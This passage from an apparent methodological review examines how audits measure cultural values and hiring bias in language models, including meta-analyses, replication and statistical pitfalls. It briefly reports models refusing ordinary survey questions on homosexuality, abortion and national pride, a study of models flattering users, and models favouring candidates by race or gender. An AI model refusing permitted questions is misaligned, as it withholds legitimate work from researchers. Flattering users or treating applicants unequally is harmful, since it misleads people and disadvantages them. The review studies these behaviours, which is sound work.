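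Nguyen and Ahmad's positions for ten models also allow a rough meta-analysis. The table below treats the models as independent and their positions as equally precise. A positive position means a model leans towards self-expression values on one axis or secular values on the other.

| Axis | Average position | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | +2.97 | +1.9 to +4.0 | −0.5 to +6.4 |
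| Traditional to secular | +0.59 | −0.9 to +2.1 | −4.3 to +5.5 |

The average model is well on the self-expression side, and a new model would probably be there too, although the prediction interval extends slightly into the other side. On the traditional-secular axis, the average could be on either side of zero, and a new model could be almost anywhere. Three of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and two to GPT, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

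The agreement between audits is partly a result of their shared method. All four used the same ten indicators, and the first three asked for single answers in English. With a different survey, models can appear to have different values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's survey to eight models and compared the answers with those of six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4 was closest to Australia and far from Jordan and Tunisia. A reviewer can therefore report a lean towards self-expression on this map, but the evidence does not establish a general preference for Western values.

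A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its values. All four Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed were on the self-expression side. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which gave models questionnaires in English and Chinese, reports that American values persist in Chinese models. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese respondents worse than it matched Americans or Poles. Qwen3-4B was also much smaller than the study's American and Polish models, so comparing the models cannot separate the effect of origin from that of size.

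Exact positions are harder to pool because a map unit does not mean the same thing in every audit. Tao and colleagues built their map from individual answers, while Nguyen and Ahmad used country averages, which vary less. Daryani and colleagues weighted the questions on each axis equally and did not rescale the result, so their 0.15 units cannot be compared with Tao and colleagues' 0.20. To put the audits on one scale, a reviewer would need the models' original answers.

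Pooling distances would be worse than pooling positions, because distances have no direction. If one audit places a model 2 units to the left of a country and another places it 2 units to the right, the average distance is 2, although the average position matches the country's exactly. Published intervals for distances can also be the wrong basis for weighting audits in a meta-analysis. Eren and colleagues report a mean distance of 2.217 ± 0.16 for Llama 3.3, but this interval reflects how the distance varies from country to country, not how far the model would move if the prompt changed.

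### When a model refuses to answer

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their 12 models. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B refused the question on national pride. Such gaps are not random, because models are most likely to refuse sensitive questions, which are also among those that best distinguish cultures. AceGPT was the only model in the study designed for Arabic speakers, so leaving it out removes the best test of whether such a model would share the general lean.

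Partial refusals can make a model look more reliable than it is. AceGPT answered only four of the 30 wordings of the question about God. Those four answers were identical, so the results table lists its variation between wordings as zero. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of the importance of God, that question became the least reliable of the ten.

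Other audits handled missing answers differently. Tao and colleagues dropped any wording that led to a refusal, which removed GPT-3.5-turbo's imitation of Libya. They report that the model refused the homosexuality question under all ten wordings for Libya, but also that it refused this question only twice across all countries. Luther and Brown excluded Google's Gemini models because they often gave unrelated responses. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again, which gives a complete set of answers but hides how often the model declined. Reviewers who pool these results without recording the refusals may mistake differences in procedure for differences between models.

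The human data have similar gaps. Daryani and colleagues note that the World Values Survey's missing answers are concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Tao and colleagues left out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each lacked valid answers to at least one question. The models they tested were furthest from African and Islamic countries, so these omissions probably make the average distance look smaller than it is.

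A reviewer can check how much refusals might matter by trying extreme values for the missing answers. The two missing models would need to average about −12.6 on the self-expression axis to bring the average of Nguyen and Ahmad's 12 models down to that of the human data. That is twice as far from zero as the most extreme model they placed, so refusals almost certainly do not explain the average lean. Refusals matter much more for an individual model. With the invented weight used earlier, changing the answer on homosexuality from 1 to 10 would move a model by about 1.4 units. Without that answer, a reviewer could not rank the model against others that are closer together than that.

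## Does a finding about one model hold for the next?

Companies replace their language models often, so an audit is most useful if its result also applies to later models. Gao and colleagues provide a good test of this because they gave the same hiring cases to 14 models released over nearly three years.

Each model received the same prompt to act as a hiring manager deciding whom to invite to a phone screen. Each also judged the same 24,024 pairs, which covered about 6,000 entry-level US job postings.

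In the table below, a positive gap means that the model output "yes" more often for candidates with White-sounding names. The last two columns show the number of pairs in which only one candidate got a "yes".

| Model | Release | Gap in points (95% interval) | Only White candidate | Only Black candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | 1,099 | 1,183 |
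| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | 428 | 467 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 | 1,016 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 | 1,234 |
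| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 | 571 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 | 881 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | 871 | 904 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 |

The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment by Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini and Grok, are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

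The table corrects the release date that Gao and colleagues give for Claude Haiku 4.5. They list October 2024, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model is dated October 2025, and *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's list of models, gives October 15, 2025. The earlier date fits Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose identifier in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* ends in 20241022. The error is probably a slip, but if Gao and colleagues tested the older model, their result applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku and not to Claude Haiku 4.5.

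### Pooling the fourteen models

Gao and colleagues report each model's results separately, but their table contains enough information for a meta-analysis. The calculation below, which is not theirs, treats each model as a study and uses the formulas introduced earlier.

1. **Find the standard errors.** A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard error is (2.43 − 1.82) / 3.92 ≈ 0.16 points. Across the models it ranges from 0.10 to 0.25.
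2. **Calculate the fixed-effect mean.** The weights add up to about 594 and the mean is −0.49 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to −0.41.
3. **Check whether the gaps differ by more than chance.** Q is about 473, when chance alone would produce about 13. I-squared is (473 − 13) / 473, or about 97%.
4. **Estimate the spread of the true gaps.** The models are not equally precise, so this takes the DerSimonian-Laird formula, a standard method for unequal weights: τ² = (Q − 13) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) ≈ 460 / 541 ≈ 0.85, where w is a model's fixed-effect weight. Tau is the square root, about 0.92 points.
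5. **Calculate the random-effects mean.** Adding 0.85 to each squared standard error makes the weights almost equal, between 1.09 and 1.16. The mean is −0.57 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the confidence interval runs from −1.07 to −0.08.
6. **Calculate the prediction interval.** The range is −0.57 ± 2.18 × √(0.85 + 0.25²), or about −2.7 to +1.5 points. This uses the older, more cautious multiplier. The newer one moves the lower end to −2.6.

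The results depend heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, so the table also shows them without it.

| Result | All 14 models | Without GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | −0.57 | −0.77 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.07 to −0.08 | −1.09 to −0.45 |
| 95% confidence interval, Hartung-Knapp | −1.20 to +0.05 | −1.24 to −0.31 |
| I-squared | 97% | 93% |
| Tau | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 95% prediction interval | −2.7 to +1.5 | −2.1 to +0.5 |

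The Hartung-Knapp method widens the confidence interval because 14 models give only a rough estimate of the spread. With all the models included, the wider interval includes zero. An analyst could therefore report either a significant average preference for Black-sounding names or no significant preference, depending on the method.

An employer choosing a new model needs the prediction interval, which extends well above and below zero. If the true gaps follow the bell-shaped distribution the method assumes, a new model would have about a 28% chance of favouring White-sounding names. Excluding GPT-3.5-turbo from the analysis lowers the chance to about 11%. Testing more pairs on the same 14 models would hardly change these figures, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between models.

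### How far to trust the prediction

Even the prediction interval may be too narrow. Two of the 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, fall outside it, which suggests that extreme models are more common than they would be in a bell-shaped distribution. The simpler estimate of tau used in the three-audit example is 1.07 points instead of 0.92, which widens the prediction interval to between −3.0 and +1.8.

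GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates and GPT-oss-120b only 13%, so a one-point gap means something different for each. An alternative is to compare models only on the pairs where they accepted one candidate and rejected the other. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, at 3.01 points, and accepted only the Black candidate 1.5 times as often as only the White one. Gemma-4-31B has a gap of just 0.67 points but a ratio of 1.8, because it rarely treated the two candidates differently. A rough meta-analysis of these ratios leads to the same conclusion as before. The prediction interval runs from about 2.5 Black-only acceptances for every White-only one to about 1.75 White-only acceptances for every Black-only one.

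The calculation also treats the models as independent, although they all judged the same candidates for the same jobs, so their random errors may be correlated. This probably matters little here, because even if those errors were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the mean would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.30.

A bigger concern is that many of the models come from the same companies. Four are from OpenAI, and two each are from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Models from one company may share training data and methods, in which case these 14 models provide less information than 14 unrelated ones would. But models from the same company can still produce different results. The gaps for Meta's two Llama models, released four months apart, differ by almost 3 points.

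Gao and colleagues also did not draw the models at random. Many are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Epoch AI tracks 240 models, so even a random sample of 14 would be small. Because the experiment used one prompt, the prediction interval applies only to new models that receive the same prompt. A different prompt could move all the gaps in the same direction.

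### A trend that rests on one model

Gao and colleagues suggest that training first moved models from favouring White-sounding names to favouring Black-sounding ones, and then towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But the most recent model in the table, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names.

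A straight line fitted to all 14 gaps moves towards Black-sounding names by about 0.46 points a year. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, it moves the other way by 0.15 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to +0.9. The later models show no clear trend, and one model from 2023 cannot represent its whole generation.

The same problem affects another of their findings. They repeated the experiment with men's and women's names on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. They report that models favouring White-sounding names also tended to favour men, and suggest that a common training process shifted both preferences. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.31 across all 13 models but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the other 12 provide no evidence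 of a link.

Audits disagree about which way GPT-3.5 was biased. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, a test of ten models on real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, in which GPT-3.5 was significantly biased against men in all three industries. Gaebler and colleagues also found that it rated women and minority candidates higher. Part of the apparent reversal between generations could therefore be specific to Gao and colleagues' task. A stronger test would give the same task to several models from 2023 and several from each later year.

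Studies of other biases don't show steady progress either. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compares fictional people invented by five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Associations with names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation rose and fell from one generation to the next, and some that had weakened returned in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Young and Matthews see more hopeful results for pain treatment, where early models showed gaps between patient groups and recent ones do not. But they caution that this finding applies only to that task, since the same model families show bias on other tasks.

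### Can training explain a reversal?

Developers build most chat models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In post-training, or alignment, it learns from examples and feedback to follow instructions and meet the developer's standards. If post-training changes how models treat different groups, a model and its successor could have opposite biases even if they were pre-trained on much the same documents.

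Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested this with 20 post-trained models and 9 that had only been pre-trained. For 177 occupations, they created pairs of candidates with different qualifications and stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Each model chose between the candidates in 70,800 pairs.

Like the calculation above, the meta-analysis treats each model as a draw from a wider distribution. On average, the post-trained models selected Black candidates 9% more often than equally qualified White ones, so in a direct contest between two such candidates, the Black candidate would win about 52% of the time. The models selected women 13% more often than men, and candidates with a disability 6% less often than those without one. All but two of the models favoured Black candidates, and every one favoured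 women.

These averages are in the same direction as the results for Gao and colleagues' later models, even though the tasks were quite different and the studies have only four models in common. This agreement makes it more likely that recent models share a lean in hiring decisions. However, Wang and colleagues tested no models from 2023, so their results cannot confirm the reversal.

Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions to isolate the effect of post-training. Post-training multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and the disadvantage for disabled candidates by about 2.5. But the pre-trained models barely distinguished between strong and weak candidates, and post-training also made the effects of education, experience and other qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Much of the increase in bias may therefore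 have occurred because models that had been choosing almost at random began to respond to everything in a résumé. Relative to the effects of qualifications, the effects of race and gender grew somewhat, while the disability penalty shrank.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) looked more closely at one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy from each stage of training. The researchers asked each copy to write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender. The table shows how much the odds of the character being a woman increased compared with the pre-trained model.

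| Model after | Odds of a female character, relative to pre-training only (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Training on example answers | 2.31 times (1.72 to 3.11) |
| Training on preferences between answers | 2.77 times (1.65 to 4.65) |
| Training on tasks that a computer can check | 3.14 times (2.14 to 4.62) |

The first post-training stage clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a further increase at each later stage. The pre-trained model also needed a differently worded prompt, which could account for some of the first change. Gadhia and colleagues could not find the cause in the example answers, where female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. If researchers cannot explain such a shift even with access to the training data, they are unlikely to predict one in a model whose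 training is secret.

### The direction can last while the size changes

Some biases carry over from one model to the next. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested models acting as a venture capital fund that had to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country.

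Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and their makers' newer models a year later, then added more models and repeat tests. In all 16 runs, covering ten models, founders from elite universities received more money on average. Facchini does not call this premium unfair, since a degree may be relevant to an investor. The premium is an example of a large, widespread effect whose persistence can be measured.

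The size of the premium varied widely. It averaged 0.47 standard deviations across the ten models, using the first run of each, and a rough 95% prediction interval runs from just above zero to about 0.9. An evaluator could reasonably expect a new model to favour elite universities, but would not know whether the effect would be trivial or large.

The premium could also change form between models. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the gap grew to 33 points in its successor. Among founders who received money, however, the extra amount for an elite degree fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An audit that recorded only the size of investments in funded start-ups would show a shrinking bias, even though the newer model turned away many more founders from less famous universities.

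From Mistral's older model to its newer one, the premium fell from about €24,100 to €19,700 but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, because the newer model's investments varied much less. A reviewer who saw only the standardised figures would conclude that the newer model was more biased.

Newer models differed from their predecessors in all four of Facchini's comparisons, but only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day. The other pairs were tested a year apart, so something else about how the companies ran the models may have changed.

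Minor updates might change models less than new generations do. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compares models on several traits for which a higher score is worse. Across four updates to a new generation, scores fell in 26 of 30 comparisons. Across three smaller updates within a generation, they fell in 12 of 22, about what chance would produce. The 30 comparisons are weak evidence because they come from only four pairs of models, and all four pairs would move in the same direction by chance about one time in eight.

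### Models of the same age can disagree

Release dates would be a useful guide to how a model behaves if models released around the same time behaved alike. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models from nine companies, all released between April 2025 and June 2026. They showed each model phrases that a child might write, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked it to imagine the writer. They then counted how often the model attributed a "masculine" phrase to a girl or a "feminine" phrase to a boy.

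| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Attributed masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4 |
| Attributed feminine phrases to boys more often than masculine phrases to girls | Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 |
| No significant difference | Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.5, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Fable 5 |

The difference was between 21 and 30 percentage points in the five models where it was significant. Averaged across all ten models, it was less than 4 points, because the two groups largely cancelled each other out. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less certain than the others because it was no longer significant when Bolzoni and Capraro left out three pairs of phrases that stated the writer's gender.

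The task comes from a 2024 study by Fulgu and Capraro, in which three OpenAI models attributed masculine phrases to girls far more often than feminine phrases to boys. In the new study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made both attributions equally often, just over 9% of the time. A reader who expected the earlier result to hold for other models would have been wrong about GPT-5.5 and most other companies' models.

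The same ten models were more consistent on a moral question. Bolzoni and Capraro asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Seven models rated violence against a man as more acceptable for at least one of the two acts, and none showed a significant difference in the other direction. The other three gave identical answers in every case. But the size of the difference again varied greatly. For abuse, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for a male victim and 1.04 for a female victim, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 5.06 and 4.79.

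How well a finding transfers therefore depends on the bias as well as the models. Bolzoni and Capraro warn against treating one model's bias, or lack of it, as typical of language models in general. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that adding either a man's or a woman's name to a résumé lowered one Gemini model's scores for an underqualified candidate but raised a Claude model's scores for a well-qualified one. Two models can therefore show the same gap between men and women and still respond in opposite ways to the presence of a name.

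### Which models should a conclusion cover?

A statement about "language models" could refer to every model ever released, the models in use today, or the decisions people make with them. Each requires a different average. The table below shows Gao and colleagues' race results under several definitions, using simple averages so that only the choice of models changes.

| Definition | Average gap in points |
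|---|---|
| All 14 models, counted equally | −0.58 |
| Eight makers, counted equally | −0.80 |
| 13 models released in 2024 or later | −0.79 |
| Four models released in 2026 | −0.86 |

The average for all released models is useful for studying the history of the technology, but it gives a discontinued model as much influence as a popular one. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, two months before the date on Gao and colleagues' paper, although some cloud companies set their own retirement schedules. The average also gives more influence to companies that release many versions. A regulator concerned with current hiring would do better to list the models in use on a particular date.

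Even that list treats a model that screens a thousand applicants like one that screens a million. To estimate the effect on applicants, each model's gap should count in proportion to the number of decisions it makes. Suppose that employers used GPT-5.4-mini for 70% of their screening, Gemini-2.5-flash for 20% and GLM-5.1 for 10%. The weighted average would be:

0.7 × (−0.14) + 0.2 × (−0.37) + 0.1 × (−1.60) ≈ −0.33 points

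Counting the three models equally would give −0.70, more than twice as much. The shares are invented, and real ones would have to come from employers or the companies that supply the models. Shares of chatbot users would be a poor substitute, because the models people chat with may not be the ones that screen job applications.

The usual weights in a meta-analysis don't solve this problem, because they depend on how precise each model's estimate is rather than how often employers use the model. In the fixed-effect calculation above, Gemma-4-31B gets the most weight (16%) because it split few pairs and so has the smallest standard error. A random-effects analysis gives the models nearly equal weights, which don't reflect how often employers use them either.

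Facchini proposes that regulators audit whole classes of models instead of relying on a test of one. This makes sense for the elite-university premium, which appeared in every model tested. For race in hiring, even after an audit of the class, the gap in any one model could still fall anywhere within a wide range.

An employer that has already chosen a model can get a more precise answer by testing that model directly. The prediction from the 14 models has a standard error of about 0.96 points. A new audit with the same prompt and kind of candidates would need roughly 250 to 1,700 pairs to match that precision, depending on how often the model treats the two candidates in a pair differently. With all 24,024 pairs, the audit's margin of error would be between 0.2 and 0.5 points, compared with about 2.1 points for the prediction.

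## Can an audit be repeated with the same result?

An audit of one model is useful to an employer only if someone who repeated it would get much the same answer. Researchers can repeat an audit in three ways:

- **Rerun it.** They send the same prompts to the same model and analyse the answers with the same code. This can reveal mistakes, and results that depended on a lucky set of answers.
- **Repeat the method on another model.** This shows whether the finding extends beyond the model first tested.
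- **Test the claim with a new method.** They change the cases, wording or format to see whether the finding depends on the original materials.

The technical terms are confusing because papers use different words for a successful rerun. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) uses "replicability". *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) uses "reproducibility", following a computing society's terminology.

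Repeating an audit can reproduce a misleading result. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran a study by Takemoto that asked models whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. Using the same model (Llama 2 7B), the same settings and 50,000 scenarios generated in the same way, they got virtually identical results, including preferences for saving men over women and fit people over less fit ones. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed, and the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The original scenarios also spread people's characteristics unevenly between the two labels, so a preference for a label could look like a preference for a kind of person.

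Other findings hold when researchers repeat the same test on newer models. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o, judging competence from faces, made the expected choice in 88% of 600 trials. On the same test, GPT-5 did so 94% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 96%. The bias is therefore not specific to GPT-4o, but these results don't show whether it would also appear with a different method.

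### How often do reruns succeed?

The clearest measured rate of reproduction comes from software engineering. Angermeir and colleagues collected 85 papers from two 2024 conferences that had experimented with language models, and limited their reruns to the 69 that used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of these seemed to provide complete code and data, and only 5 were complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues partly reproduced the results of two of the five, could not reproduce those of the other three, and fully reproduced none.

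The team ran each experiment up to 30 times and counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the new ones. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages, but in the reruns it correctly translated only 46% to 55%. The paper did not name the exact version of GPT-4, so the team may have tested a different one.

"Fully reproduced" is a hard standard to meet for a paper with many results. One of the five papers had 32 figures, of which 25 fell within the range. If each of 32 figures independently had a 95% chance of falling within its range, all of them would do so only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), even if nothing had changed. The standard is also easy to meet when results are noisy. In another paper, a measure of precision ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 identical runs, so almost any original figure would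 have passed.

Most of the failures had ordinary causes. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, 15 provided too little to use, and 8 did not name the model. Retired models were the only major obstacle specific to commercial AI, and they affected at least four of the 18 studies that had seemed ready to run.

Bias audits may be easier to rerun, since many need little more than a list of cases, a list of names and a prompt. But studies of health chatbots often leave out even that much:

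- Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies found in October 2023. Only one fully described the version of the model.
- *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* covers 43 studies. Of these, 33 identified the model or version, 12 gave a full prompt and 8 gave the date of access.
- *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers 31 studies. Of these, 23 described their prompts well enough for a rerun, but only 3 fully reported the model's settings.

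### Models that change or disappear

Even a carefully documented audit can become impossible to rerun. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that one name can refer to several models. OpenAI released three dated versions of GPT-4o, for example, and the default version can change. Companies have not always announced such changes. In an early example, researchers tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised prime numbers, and scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now rerun the GPT-3.5 tests, because both versions of that model are gone.

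Requesting a dated version of a model reduces the problem. OpenAI promises not to change these versions in ways that affect their outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how well it has kept this promise.

Audits of consumer apps are harder to repeat because the apps combine the model with other software, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and memories of past conversations. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) typed 78 prompts into the public websites of seven chatbots, three times each, to see which children were identified as at risk of obesity. They chose the websites because parents and clinicians use them, and accepted that the default settings were undocumented and could change without notice. An audit through a programming interface would have been easier to rerun, but might not have shown what those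 users see.

Bolzoni and Capraro also used apps or websites for nine of their ten models, and ran into two of these obstacles. Microsoft Copilot identified its model only as one from the GPT-5 family, so a later team cannot know whether it is testing the same one. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce suspended access to Claude Fable 5 under new export controls. By then, the researchers had collected only 25 of the 50 answers they needed to each of two questions, one about torturing a woman and the other about torturing a man.

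Access returned on July 1, and they collected the rest. To check whether the model had changed, they compared the answers from before and after the suspension. All 50 answers about a woman were identical, and the two sets of answers about a man did not differ significantly (p = 0.645). But this check was weak. Judging by the spread of the answers about a man, it could reliably detect only a change of about 0.24 points or more on the seven-point scale. The difference they report for this model between male and female torture victims is 0.10 points.

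Researchers can avoid updates and suspensions by downloading an open-weight model and keeping a copy, as Michaelov and colleagues recommend. The hardware and software that run the copy can still affect its answers. Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B on their own computer in a compressed form that stores numbers in 4 bits, and compared it with a 16-bit copy run by an online provider. The two gave almost the same pain ratings, but the online copy recommended a high opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often. The provider's software and prompt template also differed, so the compression may not be the cause. The differences between patient groups did not detectably change from one copy to the other.

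### Answers that vary with the randomness turned off

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0 it should always choose the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. But tiny rounding differences in the calculations can make a different token the most probable, which may change everything after it. Young and Matthews cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models set to behave deterministically. According to Michaelov and colleagues, closed models do not offer fully deterministic output.

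A rerun shouldn't have to match the original word for word. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that it succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results. Checking this requires running the experiment several times and reporting the average and the spread. Suppose random variation in the answers gives each run of an audit a standard error of 1.0 point, and the original finds a gap of 2.0 points while the rerun finds 0.5. Only the original is statistically significant, but the 1.5-point difference between them has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4, so the two results are compatible.

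### Fifty answers are not fifty cases

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but does not add new cases. Bolzoni and Capraro asked each question 50 times in their study of moral dilemmas and treated the answers as independent observations. Such repetition can establish that a model responds differently to a man and a woman in that dilemma, worded that way, but provides no evidence about other dilemmas. In their study of children's phrases, they averaged the ten answers to each phrase and compared 20 phrases with 20 others, so the sample size was the number of phrases.

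Treating repeated answers as separate cases is false replication, or "pseudoreplication". A hypothetical audit shows how much it matters. A researcher writes 10 vignettes (short descriptions of patients) and puts each to a model 100 times, every time in two versions that differ only in the patient's group. With pairs scored as in the earlier hiring example, the gaps in the ten vignettes are as follows, in percentage points (a positive gap favours group A):

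+30, +22, +16, +10, +8, +2, 0, −4, −10, −14

The average gap is 6.0 points in favour of A. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 pairs split, 180 in favour of A and 120 in favour of B. An analyst who treats all the pairs as independent gets:

naive standard error = √(0.3 − 0.06²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.017 = 1.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from +2.6 to +9.4 points, which looks like strong evidence of bias. But the gap varies widely between vignettes, and there are only ten of them. Clustering by vignette takes this into account. With equal numbers of calls, the analyst can simply use the ten gaps as the data. Their standard deviation is 14.0 points, so:

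clustered standard error = 14.0 / √10 ≈ 4.4 points

With the larger multiplier needed for ten observations (2.26), the interval runs from −4.0 to +16.0 points, so the audit no longer shows which group the model favours.

The naive figure is useful for describing how much the result would vary if someone reran the same ten vignettes. A rerun would probably give another gap in favour of A, but a researcher who wrote ten new vignettes could easily find a gap in favour of B.

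More calls to the model hardly reduce the standard error. The table shows the standard errors to expect from other designs if the vignettes and the model vary as much as they do here.

| Design | Pairs | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vignettes, 100 times each | 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 vignettes, 1,000 times each | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 vignettes, 10 times each | 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

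The design effect measures how much information the repetition wastes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

n is the number of answers per vignette, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same vignette. In the example, ρ is only about 0.057, but with 100 answers per vignette the design effect is about 6.6, so the 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 150 independent pairs.

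Effective sample sizes shrink by similar amounts in published studies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which tested whether Google's Gemini models flatter their users, reports 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The design effect was 5.15, so these responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main findings held in a corrected analysis. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of simulated mental health patients, warns that treating its 28,800 outputs as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small.

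Clustering is less reliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 for the standard method. When researchers compare 11 to 20 models and treat each as a cluster, the false alarm rate is 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%.

### When every answer is identical

A model that always gives the same answer about a given group causes a different problem. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, so it can't be calculated when the standard deviation is zero. In Bolzoni and Capraro's dilemmas, Llama 4 Scout answered 1 every time for both male and female victims, which gives 0/0. Qwen3.6 always answered 1 about abusing a woman and 7 about abusing a man, which gives 6/0, even though that gap is the largest the scale allows.

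When an effect size was undefined, Bolzoni and Capraro reported the averages instead of forcing a statistic. A reviewer who pooled only the defined effect sizes would leave out both Llama's equal treatment and Qwen's extreme gap. Counting undefined results as failures would be no better. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used models to simulate the participants in human experiments, and counted a result as a failure when the answers varied too little to calculate an effect.

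Inverse-variance weighting also fails, because a study with a standard error of zero gets infinite weight. Some uncertainty remains even after 50 identical answers, since a model that gave a different answer 5% of the time would still produce 50 identical answers in about one attempt in 13. Reporting the gap in its original units avoids the undefined effect size, but measuring how much the gap varies between questions requires testing more questions.

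### An audit of pain management

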